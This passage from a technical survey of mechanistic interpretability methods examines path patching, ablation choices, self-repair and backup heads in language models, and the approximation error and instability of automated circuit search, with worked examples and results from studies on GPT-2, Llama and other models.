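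Merullo and colleagues then studied a second task, in which a prompt lists three coloured objects and asks for the colour of one. They selected the highest-scoring 2% of heads at each stage, and 25 of the 32 heads were the same as in the indirect object circuit. The model answered only 49.6% of these questions correctly. Its inhibition heads were active but suppressed all the colours instead of just the wrong ones. When they made three inhibition heads and the negative name mover behave more as they do in the indirect object task, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the later name movers changed as expected from the indirect object circuit. This supports an edge more strongly than further patching on the original prompts would, because a prediction from one task was tested on another. It supports an influence of the inhibition heads on the name movers, which may or may not pass partly through MLPs.

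Other researchers use path patching as one step in a longer analysis. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) studied how GPT-2 medium completes syllogisms such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". Ordinary patching pointed to a head in layer 11 that suppresses the repeated term B. They then used path patching to trace that head's inputs and found four induction heads in layers 5 to 7.

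*Automated* versions replace the researcher's judgement about which heads matter with a threshold. Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, start from the logits, keep the heads whose effects stand out from the average by a chosen number of standard deviations, and make those heads the next receivers. Testing every head at every step is expensive, so their accelerated path patching first removes unpromising heads:

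1. Score the heads by their weights and activations, and prune those with low scores.
2. Prune the full set separately by how much activations differ between clean and corrupted prompts.
3. Combine the heads that survive either pruning.
4. Run automated path patching on the combined set.

The pruning reduced the number of candidate heads by 56% on average, and the whole procedure needed roughly 60 to 93% less computation than path patching on the full model. For the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the accelerated version found 18 of the 21 heads that ordinary automated path patching found, plus one other. On the Greater-Than task, it found seven of the eight original heads but added 11 more. In GPT-2 large, it found only 92 of the 193 heads in the indirect object circuit.

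When the pruning discards a head, the circuit can lose other heads too, because the search works backwards and never looks for the discarded head's senders. If a discarded head carried a signal between two surviving ones, the circuit may contain both with no edge between them. Andersen and colleagues compared the sets of heads, not the connections, so the agreement between the two methods is little evidence that they find the same connections. The ordinary version is also not a fixed standard, since it gave 221 heads in one of their comparisons and 121 in another for the indirect object task in the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B.

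Researchers often use path patching to find important heads. *The Same But Different* (2024), which compares models trained in different languages, treats it as the field's standard technique for identifying these heads, whose roles then need separate analysis. Each run measures something about a connection, but published circuits often include only the list of heads.

### Patch-effect graphs

Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri (2026), in *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability*, propose a score for edges that does not isolate any path. They patch clean activations into a corrupted run. Let $E_u$ be the resulting rise in the correct answer's logit when they patch node $u$, and let $E_{u,v}$ be the rise when they patch $u$ and a later node $v$ together. Their "direct-influence" weight is the average of

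$$w(u \to v) = E_{u,v} - E_u$$

They interpret a large positive weight as a sign that $v$ mediates part of the effect of $u$, but three small systems show that it isn't one. In each system, every node is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

| System | $E_u$ | $E_v$ | $E_{u,v}$ | $w(u \to v)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ and $v$ are unconnected; the output is $u + v$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| $v$ copies $u$; the output is $v$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
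| $u$ and $v$ are unconnected; the output is $u$ OR $v$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The weight is 1 when the nodes have no connection and 0 when $v$ carries everything that $u$ does. It measures how much $v$ still adds once $u$ is clean. The reverse difference, $E_{u,v} - E_v$, is more useful because it gives the part of $u$'s effect that bypasses $v$. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri also calculate this difference but call it mediation, although a complete mediator again scores 0. No formula based on these three effects can distinguish the chain from the OR system, because the effects have the same values in both. An experimenter can distinguish them by recording $v$ while patching $u$, because $v$ changes only in the chain.

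Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri measured the influence on $v$'s activation for a sample of pairs in GPT-2 small. They selected 50 pairs whose patch effects correlated strongly across prompts and compared them with 50 random pairs. The average influence was 0.373 for the selected pairs and 0.122 for the random ones. It was statistically significant for all 50 selected pairs, but also for 29 of the random ones. Influence was so common partly because each node is the whole residual stream at one layer and token position, and whatever is in the stream at one layer generally flows on to the next. If every such node is on the list, only nodes in neighbouring layers can have a direct connection, so an influence across several layers is always mediated.

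Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri did not build a full direct-influence graph, which would have required 7,140 joint patches per prompt. Their main graphs connect nodes whose patch effects correlate across prompts. Such correlations can arise simply because some prompts make many nodes matter more. A classifier using these graphs told two kinds of corrupted prompt apart with perfect accuracy, but it did equally well using the raw patch effects without any edges.

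## What removing components shows, and how networks compensate

Ablation is less targeted than path patching because it affects everything that uses the component's output. The result depends on the value that replaces that output and on how the rest of the network responds.

### What replaces the missing output

Four kinds of ablation are common.

| Ablation | Replacement | Question it answers | Main weakness |
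|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | What happens if the component writes nothing? | It also removes the constant part of the output, which later components may rely on |
| Mean | The average output over a reference set | How much depends on what the component adds for this prompt? | No prompt may produce the average value |
| Resample | The output on another prompt | What happens if the component carries information about a different prompt? | Results vary with the prompt drawn |
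| Optimal | The constant that harms performance least | How well can the network do with no prompt-specific information from the component? | The constant has to be fitted for each task |

Mueller (2024) notes in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that researchers generally don't consider zero ablation principled unless zero is the component's default value, as it is for a sparse autoencoder feature. Zero and mean ablation both replace a component with a constant. Optimal ablation uses the constant that does the least damage, so it can do no more damage than either of them. A search that scores components one at a time against a fixed threshold will therefore keep the same components or fewer if it uses optimal ablation.

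Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put these replacements on a single scale. In their main task, a language model judges whether a statement is true, and each true statement has a false partner that differs only in the attribute it asserts. Let a component's activation be $a$ on the statement and $a'$ on its partner, with midpoint $m$. Replacing the activation with $v$ then amounts to a dose of

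$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(v-m)}{a-a'}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the component as it was, 0 removes the difference between the two statements, and −1 gives it the partner's value. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement, 3 on the false one and 4 on average over the dataset. For the true statement, mean ablation is a dose of 0, but zero ablation is a dose of −4, far beyond the false statement's value at −1. For another pair, with activations of 4.6 on the true statement and 4.4 on the false one, mean ablation is a dose of −5 for the true statement.

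This also happens in the indirect object circuit. Mean-ablating name movers 9.6 and 9.9 gives a median dose of about 0 for both, but the dose falls outside the range from −1 to 1 for 40% of prompt pairs with head 9.6 and only 8% with head 9.9. The same procedure is therefore a harsher test of head 9.6 than of head 9.9.

The dose also changes an edge's measured strength. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, Ahmad and colleagues measured how a neuron in layer 31 responds to two earlier neurons that carry about half of the true-or-false verdict. According to their fitted line, the later neuron lowers the margin for the correct verdict by 0.79 in the intact model, by 0.39 at a dose of 0, and by almost nothing at a dose of −1. The earlier neurons therefore shift its contribution by 0.40 or 0.80, depending on the dose. A search with a threshold of 0.5 would drop the edge at a dose of 0 and keep it at −1.

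### The Hydra effect

The backup heads in GPT-2 small could have been peculiar to that model. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For every attention layer and MLP, they measured two effects on the logit of the model's top answer. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to that logit, calculated with the normalisation scale fixed. The total effect is how much the logit changes when the layer's output is replaced with its values on 15 other prompts, one at a time, and all later layers can respond.

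For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer did less damage than losing its direct contribution alone, although ablation should do at least as much because it may also disrupt later layers. The two measures correlated only weakly, except in the late layers.

McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer and recalculated the direct effect of every later one. In one example, they ablated attention layer 18, and layer 20 then contributed more to the top answer while the other attention layers' contributions barely changed. They called this compensation the Hydra effect. The late MLPs had been lowering the top answer's logit, and after the ablation they lowered it less.

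McGrath and colleagues describe the two responses with a toy model, $y = x + f$, in which $x$ normally equals some input $u$:

$$
\text{erasure: } f = -x \qquad\qquad \text{self-repair: } f = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
$$

Setting $x$ to 0 leaves $y$ unchanged, at 0 with erasure and at $u$ with self-repair. It also raises $f$ by $u$ in both cases, so the change in $f$ cannot distinguish them. The value of $f$ before the ablation can, because it is $-u$ with erasure and 0 with self-repair. In both cases $x$ influences $f$, and an experimenter who ablates $x$ and looks only at $y$ will miss the edge from $x$ to $f$.

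When a layer was ablated, later layers made up for much, but not all, of the lost logit. Compensation was strongest for the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the loss. At layer 23 of 32, the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in how much later layers compensated. Attention layers contributed more to the compensation when the ablated layer was early. At layer 23, nearly all of it came from MLPs that lowered the answer's logit less than they had before the ablation.

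Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout, a training method that switches off random units, produces backup heads. This Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require dropout, though dropout may still encourage it.

### Rescaling and anti-erasure neurons

According to Ahmad and colleagues, Rushing and Nanda's 2024 follow-up found that self-repair comes partly from normalisation and partly from a small number of anti-erasure neurons, and that the process is too noisy to have a single explanation.

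Ablating a component that writes a large vector often shrinks the residual stream, and the final normalisation then scales up what remains, which can look like self-repair. If the stream's norm falls from 10 to 8, every remaining contribution to the logits grows by 25%. The surviving components appear to compensate even though their outputs haven't changed, so this kind of repair isn't evidence of an edge between them and the ablated component. Anti-erasure neurons are late MLP neurons that write in the opposite direction to an earlier head's output, and write less when that head is ablated. Because their output does change, the head must influence them, either directly or through other components.

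All these studies measured compensation by what a component writes directly to the logits. Ahmad and colleagues point out that this measure is less reliable for components further from the output, and they think this is why earlier work found compensating components only in late layers.

### Chains that carry no effect

Mueller argues that experiments which change one component and watch the output miss causes in predictable ways. One problem is overdetermination, the OR case from earlier, in which several causes are each sufficient. Another is preemption, in which one cause acts but a second would have acted in its absence. In the standard example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later, so taking away Suzy's throw would not have saved the bottle.

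A can also have no effect on C even when the edges A → B and B → C are both real. In an example that Mueller takes from Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker (A), the hiker ducks (B), and the hiker survives (C). The boulder makes the hiker duck, and ducking saves the hiker's life, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder.

Mueller cites two conditions from Joseph Halpern that together guarantee that A affects C. B must lie on every causal path from A to C, and A must be able to produce every value that B can take. The hiker example fails the first condition because the boulder also threatens the hiker directly. A chain with only one path can still fail the second. Suppose A is 0 or 1, B is $2 + A$, and C is 1 whenever B is positive. Changing A changes B, and setting B to zero changes C. But A can only make B equal 2 or 3, so changing A never changes C.

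Mueller expects these conditions to fail in most networks, since many components influence B together and many paths bypass it. The main exception is a bottleneck such as the whole residual stream. Arrows from A to B and from B to C in a circuit diagram are therefore not evidence that A influences C, and finding no effect of A on C doesn't refute either arrow.

For the same reason, a search that keeps only components with an effect on the final output can miss the early steps of a computation. Marks and colleagues found a circuit that continues numbered lists in the small language model Pythia 70M. It included a layer-3 feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but no edges leading into that feature. Mueller repeated the search, measuring effects on the feature's activation instead of on the logits. This revealed a chain from features for particular numbers, through features for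 sequences of numbers, to features for increasing sequences. It also found features for numbered citations, which may only reflect the prompts used. Mueller calls the case an anecdote, but it shows that measuring an edge by its effect on the receiving component can recover steps that a search based on the final output misses. The drawback is that many more components then qualify for the circuit.

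### Finding backups by removing the primaries first

If a backup matters only once the primary components are gone, one way to find it is to remove them first. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen primary set $S$. Write $z_M$ for the logits when the components in $M$ are ablated. The score of a candidate $u$ is

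$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}\left(z_S - z_{S\cup\{u\}}\right) - \mathcal{E}\left(z_\emptyset - z_{\{u\}}\right)$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits. It is the variance of that change across possible next tokens, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. The score is positive if $u$ matters more once $S$ is gone.

Gong and colleagues tested this on the indirect object circuit, with the three name movers as $S$. Ablating the name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. The team then ranked the other 141 heads and checked how high the eight documented backups ranked. The table gives the ROC-AUC, the probability that a random backup ranks above a random non-backup head, so 0.5 is chance.

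| Ranking | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Single ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best score computed from the intact model | 0.665 |
| Ablation after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Increase in effect after removing the name movers | 0.941 |

The result depends on which heads are removed. When other sets of three heads were removed instead, matched for depth and for the damage their removal causes, the ROC-AUC fell to about 0.40.

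Gong and colleagues also prove that scores from the intact model can miss a backup entirely. Let $q$ be 1 if the primary set is present and 0 if not, let the backup's activation be $b = 1$, and let the output be $q + (1-q)b$. In the intact model, changing $b$ doesn't affect the output and its gradient is zero, just as for a component that isn't connected to the output. When the primary set is removed, the output equals $b$.

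This construction also shows that a high score is not evidence of an edge. The backup's activation is 1 whether or not the primary set is present, so nothing passes from the primary set to the backup. Removing the primary set changes only how much the output depends on the backup. GPT-2 small has similar cases. Backup heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and come before name mover 10.0, so no name mover can influence them. If their effect grows after the name movers are removed, it must be because later parts of the network use their output differently.

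A second experiment gives better evidence about edges. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but froze candidate backups at their outputs from the intact run. Freezing the eight documented backups removed a further 0.57 of the logit difference, and freezing their method's top eight removed 0.90. Freezing random sets of eight removed 0.27, with a spread of 0.37. Freezing a head can affect the result only if the head's output would otherwise have changed, so the name movers must influence at least some of the frozen heads. The experiment doesn't identify which heads they influence or by what route.

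Rescaling does not explain the result. When the normalisation scales were held at their clean values, the ROC-AUC rose to 0.983 and the documented backup components kept about 80% of their increase.

The 0.941 is not fully independent evidence, because Wang and colleagues had also identified the backups by ablating the name movers first. A score closer to their procedure reached 0.971. Evidence from other settings is weaker. In eleven of twelve tests across four kinds of mechanism, the new score agreed with the amount of repair measured by freezing, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

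### Pinning downstream heads

Another approach is to stop possible backups from responding at all. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues patch a set of heads M while holding some later heads W at their values from the starting run. They call the pinned heads witnesses, a term from the philosophy of causation. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits the bottle, Suzy's throw makes a difference again. For noising, with clean prompt $a$ and corrupted prompt $a'$, the effect becomes

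$$Y(a, M(a), W(a)) - Y(a, M(a'), W(a))$$

Nobody knows in advance which heads to pin, so the method averages over random choices. In the indirect object circuit, pinning raises the name movers' score from 0.14 to 1.16 and lowers their backups' score from 0.74 to 0.60, which reverses their order.

Pinning heads freezes their outputs, which also blocks the routes through which other heads normally act. If we pin the name movers, the S-inhibition heads will look unimportant because they act largely through the name movers, even though the edge between the two groups is real. The more heads we pin, the closer a head's score comes to measuring only its direct effect on the output.

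The same paper introduces JuntaLearner, a search method that scores sets of heads without trying every combination. Each head has an adjustable number that determines how likely it is to be selected. At every step the method:

1. draws sets of heads according to these numbers;
2. patches each set, with a chosen share of later heads pinned, and measures the effect;
3. adjusts the numbers so that sets with large effects become more likely.

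The sets of heads start large, so a primary head and its backup are likely to be patched together. The sets then shrink to separate the heads that matter from the others.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested JuntaLearner on five tasks in each of three models. One measure was how much of the task performance disappears when the circuit is patched, and another subtracted the average damage to other tasks from that loss. With one setting per model, JuntaLearner averaged 0.65 and 0.48 on these measures, against 0.64 and 0.47 for patching heads one at a time. The best setting for each task and measure reached 0.67 and 0.54, but these figures are optimistic because the settings were chosen using the same scores. JuntaLearner's clearer advantage is speed on a large model. For the slowest task in Llama-3.1-8B, training took about 15 minutes, while patching every head separately took 97.

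Training on sets of heads improved the results in all three models. Pinning every eligible head lowered all the scores on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-1.7B, it made circuits more specific to their task but worse on the other measures. Pinning can reveal a component that its backups hide, as it does for the name movers, but it does not produce better circuits in general. JuntaLearner ranks heads but does not test the edges between them.

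### Backup or standing opposition

Ahmad and colleagues think that much of what looks like repair is not a response to damage at all. In their account, some components oppose the main signal all the time, and ablation only removes what they were opposing. They found one or two neurons per model that carried over half of the true-or-false verdict, changed their dose, and measured how much a later component B contributed to the correct verdict. Between doses of −1 and 1, the contribution was roughly

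$$E_B(\lambda) = \text{own}_B + \gamma_B\,\lambda$$

B is called a counterweight if $\gamma_B$ is negative and a relay if it is positive. Of 81 later units across four models, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. In Gemma-2-9B, for example, one neuron lowered the margin on true statements by 1.42 in the intact model but raised it by 0.47 after the main neurons' values were replaced with their values on the paired false statements.

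Lines fitted to the results at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at 0.5 and −0.5 fairly well, explaining 65 to 91% of the variance depending on the model. But a quadratic curve through the same three points had less than a sixth of the line's squared error, so the relation between dose and result is only approximately linear. It also levels off beyond −1, and zero ablation may fall in that range.

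Ahmad and colleagues applied the same method to name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in GPT-2 small, using prompts with the two names swapped. Seven of the ten later heads in their list followed the linear pattern, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope was −0.886, for negative name mover 10.7, and the next steepest was −0.127, for backup head 11.2.

A negative slope can also occur without opposition. If $\text{own}_B$ is large enough, B helps in the intact model and helps more when the primary signal disappears. The earlier interaction measurements include both cases. After the name movers were ablated, head 11.2 behaved like a counterweight, while head 10.2, which was already slightly helpful, behaved like a partly active backup.

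Averaging could also hide a backup that switches on abruptly, because each point on the fitted lines combines hundreds of prompt pairs. If the backup switches on at a different dose for each prompt, its average contribution will still rise smoothly. To tell the explanations apart, an experimenter would have to lower the dose of A in small steps on individual prompts and record B's own output, then remove A again with B frozen.

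| Explanation | B's effect before A is removed | B's output as the dose falls | Freezing B after A is removed | Edge from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight | Works against the answer | Changes gradually from the start | Performance drops | Yes, active in the intact model |
| Switched backup | Little or none | Stays flat, then changes past a threshold | Performance drops | Yes, but only for large changes in A |
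| Overlap further downstream | Little or none | Does not change | No difference | None needed |
| Rescaling by normalisation | Supports the answer | Does not change | No difference | None needed |

The freezing experiment by Gong and colleagues is evidence that the last two rows do not fully explain repair in the indirect object circuit, but it cannot distinguish a counterweight from a switched backup. The difference matters because small changes to A, or gradients, can detect an edge to a counterweight but will miss an edge to a backup that reacts only when A is nearly gone.

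An omitted mediator can distort such a measurement, as the results for head 11.10, the other negative name mover, show. As the dose to the two name movers fell, head 11.10's contribution first dropped and then rose. When Ahmad and colleagues changed head 10.7 along with the name movers, the response became almost linear, and the variance explained by a straight line rose from 41% to 97%. They conclude that the name movers affect head 11.10 largely through head 10.7. A graph without head 10.7 would have had an edge from the name movers to head 11.10 whose weight changed with the dose, with nothing in the graph to explain why.

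The weights give some support for direct reading. In the four larger models, later units tended to have steeper slopes when what they read more closely matched what the main neurons write, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. But the match predicted a unit's effect in the intact model about equally well, so it may partly identify units that are important even when nothing is removed.

### AND, OR and additive connections

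As the earlier examples showed, noising misses the inputs of an OR and denoising misses those of an AND. Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use this to classify edges. They run a circuit search twice, once with noising and once with denoising, and compare the two circuits:

- An edge that only noising finds belongs to an AND.
- An edge that only denoising finds belongs to an OR.
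- An edge that both find is additive.

An experiment on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small tested whether edges were correctly labeled as AND, OR or additive. It removed one or two edges into the same receiver, 30 times for each receiver, in circuits from three search methods. Removing two AND edges changed the output about as much as removing one. Removing one OR edge had little effect. Removing two additive edges did much more damage than removing one.

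The classification explains why a published circuit may omit real edges. Chen and colleagues show that the smallest circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour needs every AND edge and every additive edge, but only one edge from each OR, so a search that rewards small circuits will discard the other OR edges. Searches that estimate effects from gradients find none of the OR edges when they use noising, while the other two types of search find some. Chen and colleagues also report that ORs typically join backup paths for the same function, while ANDs often join paths for different functions that are both necessary.

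The labels depend on the sizes of the two circuits. If the noising search keeps more edges than the denoising search, some additive edges will appear only in the noising circuit and be mislabeled as ANDs. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping the same number of edges in both. Their removal experiment is partly circular, because an edge is missing from the noising circuit precisely when removing it does little. They also measured the final output, so an overlap that arises after the receiver could be mistaken for an OR at the receiver. The scheme has no category for an edge that suppresses its receiver or for a counterweight such as head 10.7.

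### Reading a null result

If an experimenter ablates A and the answer doesn't change, the model can produce the answer without A's usual output on those prompts and with that replacement value. This result is enough to predict what the same ablation will do again, but A may still have contributed to the answer in the intact run, with a backup taking over after the ablation. The result also provides very little evidence about an edge from A to B.

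The easiest next step is to check B's activation in the run already done. If it changed, A influences B, whether or not the answer changed. If it didn't, two routes from A to B may have cancelled, or another component may have supplied B with the same information. The experimenter can then patch only A's term in B's input, at several strengths and with the suspected backups ablated. If B's activation still doesn't change, any direct edge from A to B is negligible under those conditions, and the experimenter can reasonably leave it out of the graph for those prompts.

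## Automated circuit search: approximation error, repeated runs and rival circuits

Path patching is practical for testing a few suspected connections, but a search that starts without suspicions has far more to test. If each head's query, key and value count as separate receivers, GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges between its input, heads, MLPs and output. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026), exact scoring takes two runs per edge per prompt, which comes to about 6.5 million runs for 100 prompts. Automated methods take shortcuts that affect what a surviving edge means.

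### From greedy pruning to gradients

Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) in 2023. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) summarises the method: it removes edges one at a time, measures how much each removal hurts performance on the task, and keeps an edge only if the damage exceeds a threshold. ACDC removes an edge by replacing the value it carries with one from a corrupted prompt or with an average. The search is greedy. It tests each edge on the graph as pruned so far, so the order of the tests can change which edges remain. If either of two edges is enough for the receiver, ACDC deletes whichever it tests first and keeps the other.

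Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once. For an edge from A to B, its score is

$$\text{score}(A \to B) = \big(o_A(\text{corrupted}) - o_A(\text{clean})\big)^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_B}$$

where $o_A$ is A's output, $x_B$ is B's input and $L$ is the task metric, such as the logit difference. One run on each prompt gives every difference, and one backward pass through the clean run gives every gradient. Three passes therefore score all 32,491 edges for a pair of prompts.

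The score estimates how much $L$ would change if only A's term in B's input took its corrupted value and everything after B could respond. Lieberum and colleagues used this edge intervention, so a high score supports the claim that B reads A directly, apart from the effect of normalisation. But like path patching, it measures the effect on the output, so B may respond even if the score is zero.

A gradient reliably predicts the effect of small changes only. Suppose $L = a^2$ and the patch moves $a$ from 1 to 3. The true change in $L$ is 8, but the slope at 1 is 2, so the first-order estimate is 2 × 2 = 4. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the slope at several points between the two prompts. Here the average slope is 4, so the estimate is 4 × 2 = 8, which is correct.

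Integrated gradients can also measure a different effect from an edge intervention. The usual version interpolates the whole input, so every activation changes together, while an edge intervention changes only one. Suppose $L = ab$, and both activations fall linearly from 1 to 0 as the input goes from clean to corrupted. Corrupting $a$ in the clean run (noising) changes $L$ by −1, which the plain gradient estimates correctly. Restoring $a$ in the corrupted run (denoising) leaves $L$ unchanged. Along the interpolated path, the slope with respect to $a$ is $b$, which averages 0.5, so EAP-IG returns −0.5, halfway between the two effects. A gap between the plain-gradient and EAP-IG scores may therefore come from an interaction between activations rather than an error in either score.

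The full graph includes every head and MLP, but the search can remove mediators when it applies its threshold. Suppose A contributes 0.3 to the logit difference through its direct edge to B, and 0.2 through each of five heads between them. A threshold of 0.25 keeps the direct edge and deletes the other five routes, although A's total contribution through B is 1.3. A reader who patches A and attributes the whole change to the remaining edge will overstate that edge's effect by a factor of more than four. A threshold of 0.35 would delete the direct edge too, leaving no connection between A and B.

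### The error of the first-order estimate

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured how far the first-order estimate misses. They studied whole components, but edge scores use the same linear approximation and should fail for the same reasons, though perhaps by different amounts. If a patch changes an activation by $\delta$, the true effect on the metric $M$ is

$$\Delta = \nabla M^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

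where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps the first term and drops the rest. Zhang and Wang found that the second term usually dominates the error and that most of it arises downstream. The curvature of the whole network exceeded the curvature at the patched component by a factor of 2 to 66, and the two hardly correlated (0.04). When they corrected the estimate for the component's own curvature, the error rose above 750%. So even if B responds to A in a perfectly linear way, the score of the edge between them can be badly wrong because of what happens after B.

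A second backward pass gives the product $H\delta$ without computing $H$ itself, so a second-order correction is computationally practical. If the patch is large, the correction can split it into steps and recompute the slope and curvature at each. The table gives the average error on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | First-order estimate | With correction | Correction in five steps |
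|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

Across the fourteen model-task pairs, the single correction reduced the error by 4 to 62% in twelve cases and by 92% in one. In the remaining case, on Pythia-410M, it more than doubled the error because the patch was too large for a second-order approximation. Zhang and Wang also report a reduction of 72 to 90% for attention heads, but only one of the fourteen pairs improved that much.

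The large error on the factual tasks remains unexplained. Integrating the gradient of a single head along the path of its patch should approach the true effect as the steps get finer, but with ten steps the error on factual recall was still 41% in Gemma-2-2B and 64% in Pythia-410M. Either the effect changes very abruptly along the path, or the estimate and the patch measure slightly different things.

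A correction that uses only the starting point cannot account for an abrupt change further along. Let $M = \max(0, a - 2)$ and move $a$ from 1 to 3. The true effect is 1, but the slope and curvature at 1 are both zero, so the estimate is 0 with or without the correction. Splitting the move into five steps gives an estimate of 0.8. A backup head that responds only to a large loss behaves like this, and so would an edge leading to it.

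Zhang and Wang also propose a warning score, the size of the second term divided by the size of the first. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components, including 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large, so a flag is a reason to check an estimate but not to discard it.

Approximation error can make a search drop a head that belongs in the circuit. Exact patching ranks previous-token head 4.11 in GPT-2 small (which Zhang and Wang label a duplicate-token head) seventh on the indirect object task. The first-order estimate of its effect is 4.4 times too small and ranks it 27th, so a search that kept 20 heads would miss it. The induction heads would then appear without one of their two known sources. The warning score for this head was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

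Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, estimate the errors by sampling them. On a single prompt, the errors of many components tend to have the same sign, so their method runs as follows:

1. Estimate every component's effect from the gradient.
2. Patch a small sample exactly, spread evenly over large and small estimates.
3. Add the sample's median error to every unmeasured estimate.
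4. Spend the remaining budget on exact patches of the largest estimates.

With 256 exact measurements per layer, this correction reduced the average error for MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B by 17 to 26%, compared with using the same time only to exactly patch the neurons with the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues calculated the correction from the largest estimates instead, the error nearly doubled on two of the three tasks.

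They also tried to apply corrections from earlier prompts to new ones. For effects averaged over many prompts, this lowered the error on factual completion by 75 to 79%, without any exact measurement on the new prompts. But on the indirect object task in Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52%. The calibration favoured prompts on which a head's estimated effect was large, and the errors on those prompts may not be typical.

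A simpler remedy for a finished circuit is to patch its surviving edges exactly. For 30 edges and 100 prompts, this takes about 6,000 runs, roughly a thousandth of the number needed for the full graph. It identifies edges whose effects the approximation overestimated, but it can't recover those it underestimated, such as the edges of head 4.11. Exactly patching a sample of the rejected edges would at least show how often the search discards important ones.

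### Variation between prompts

Exact edge scores also vary from prompt to prompt. Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on individual prompts, and the standard deviation was often close to half the mean. For EAP scores, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation added variation.

The average can still be estimated well despite variation of this size. If the standard deviation is half the mean, 100 prompts give a standard error of 5% of the mean. But it is harder to predict the score on any one prompt from the average. If an edge's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation equal to their mean, the edge has the opposite sign on about 16% of prompts, and an arrow labelled "excites" would be wrong on those prompts.

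The cut-off makes the problem worse, because a small change in score can move an edge into or out of the circuit. Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on changed data, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They measured agreement between circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. They also recorded the circuit error, the proportion of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

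| Change to the data | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same prompts with replacement | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New prompts from a related dataset | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges. Resampling surprisingly disturbs a circuit more than new prompts do, perhaps because a resampled dataset leaves out over a third of the original prompts and repeats others. The paraphrasing test also omitted subject-verb agreement, so the averages cover different tasks and the order of the rows deserves little weight.

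The share of runs that select each edge shows which edges are unstable, which an average Jaccard index does not. This share can be calculated from the same resampled runs. For example, suppose a search returns 20 edges each time. If 14 of them always appear and the other six are new in every run, the index is 0.54, and the 14 stable edges are worth investigating. If 28 edges each appear in 72% of runs, the index is almost the same, at 0.56, but the search has found no edge that it always selects.

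### Variation between methods

Changing the search settings can have a larger effect than changing the prompts. On the Greater-Than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues compared seven combinations of estimator, averaging rule and replacement value. One circuit had 28 edges and another had 10, and their index of 0.086 means that they shared only three. Both disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the prompts, so circuit error gives no reason to prefer either. (Because of the difference in size, the index could not have exceeded 0.36.)

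The lowest overlap on the indirect object task, 0.071, is weaker evidence because it comes from circuits that failed to reproduce the model's behaviour. Those circuits had between 3 and 12 edges, and every one disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. Their low overlap may reflect the failed searches more than the model.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits across six tasks and five models, with 1,000 prompts per task. For each prompt, they selected the highest-scoring 10% of nodes and included every edge that connects those nodes in the network. They did not score the edges, so their results concern only the nodes.

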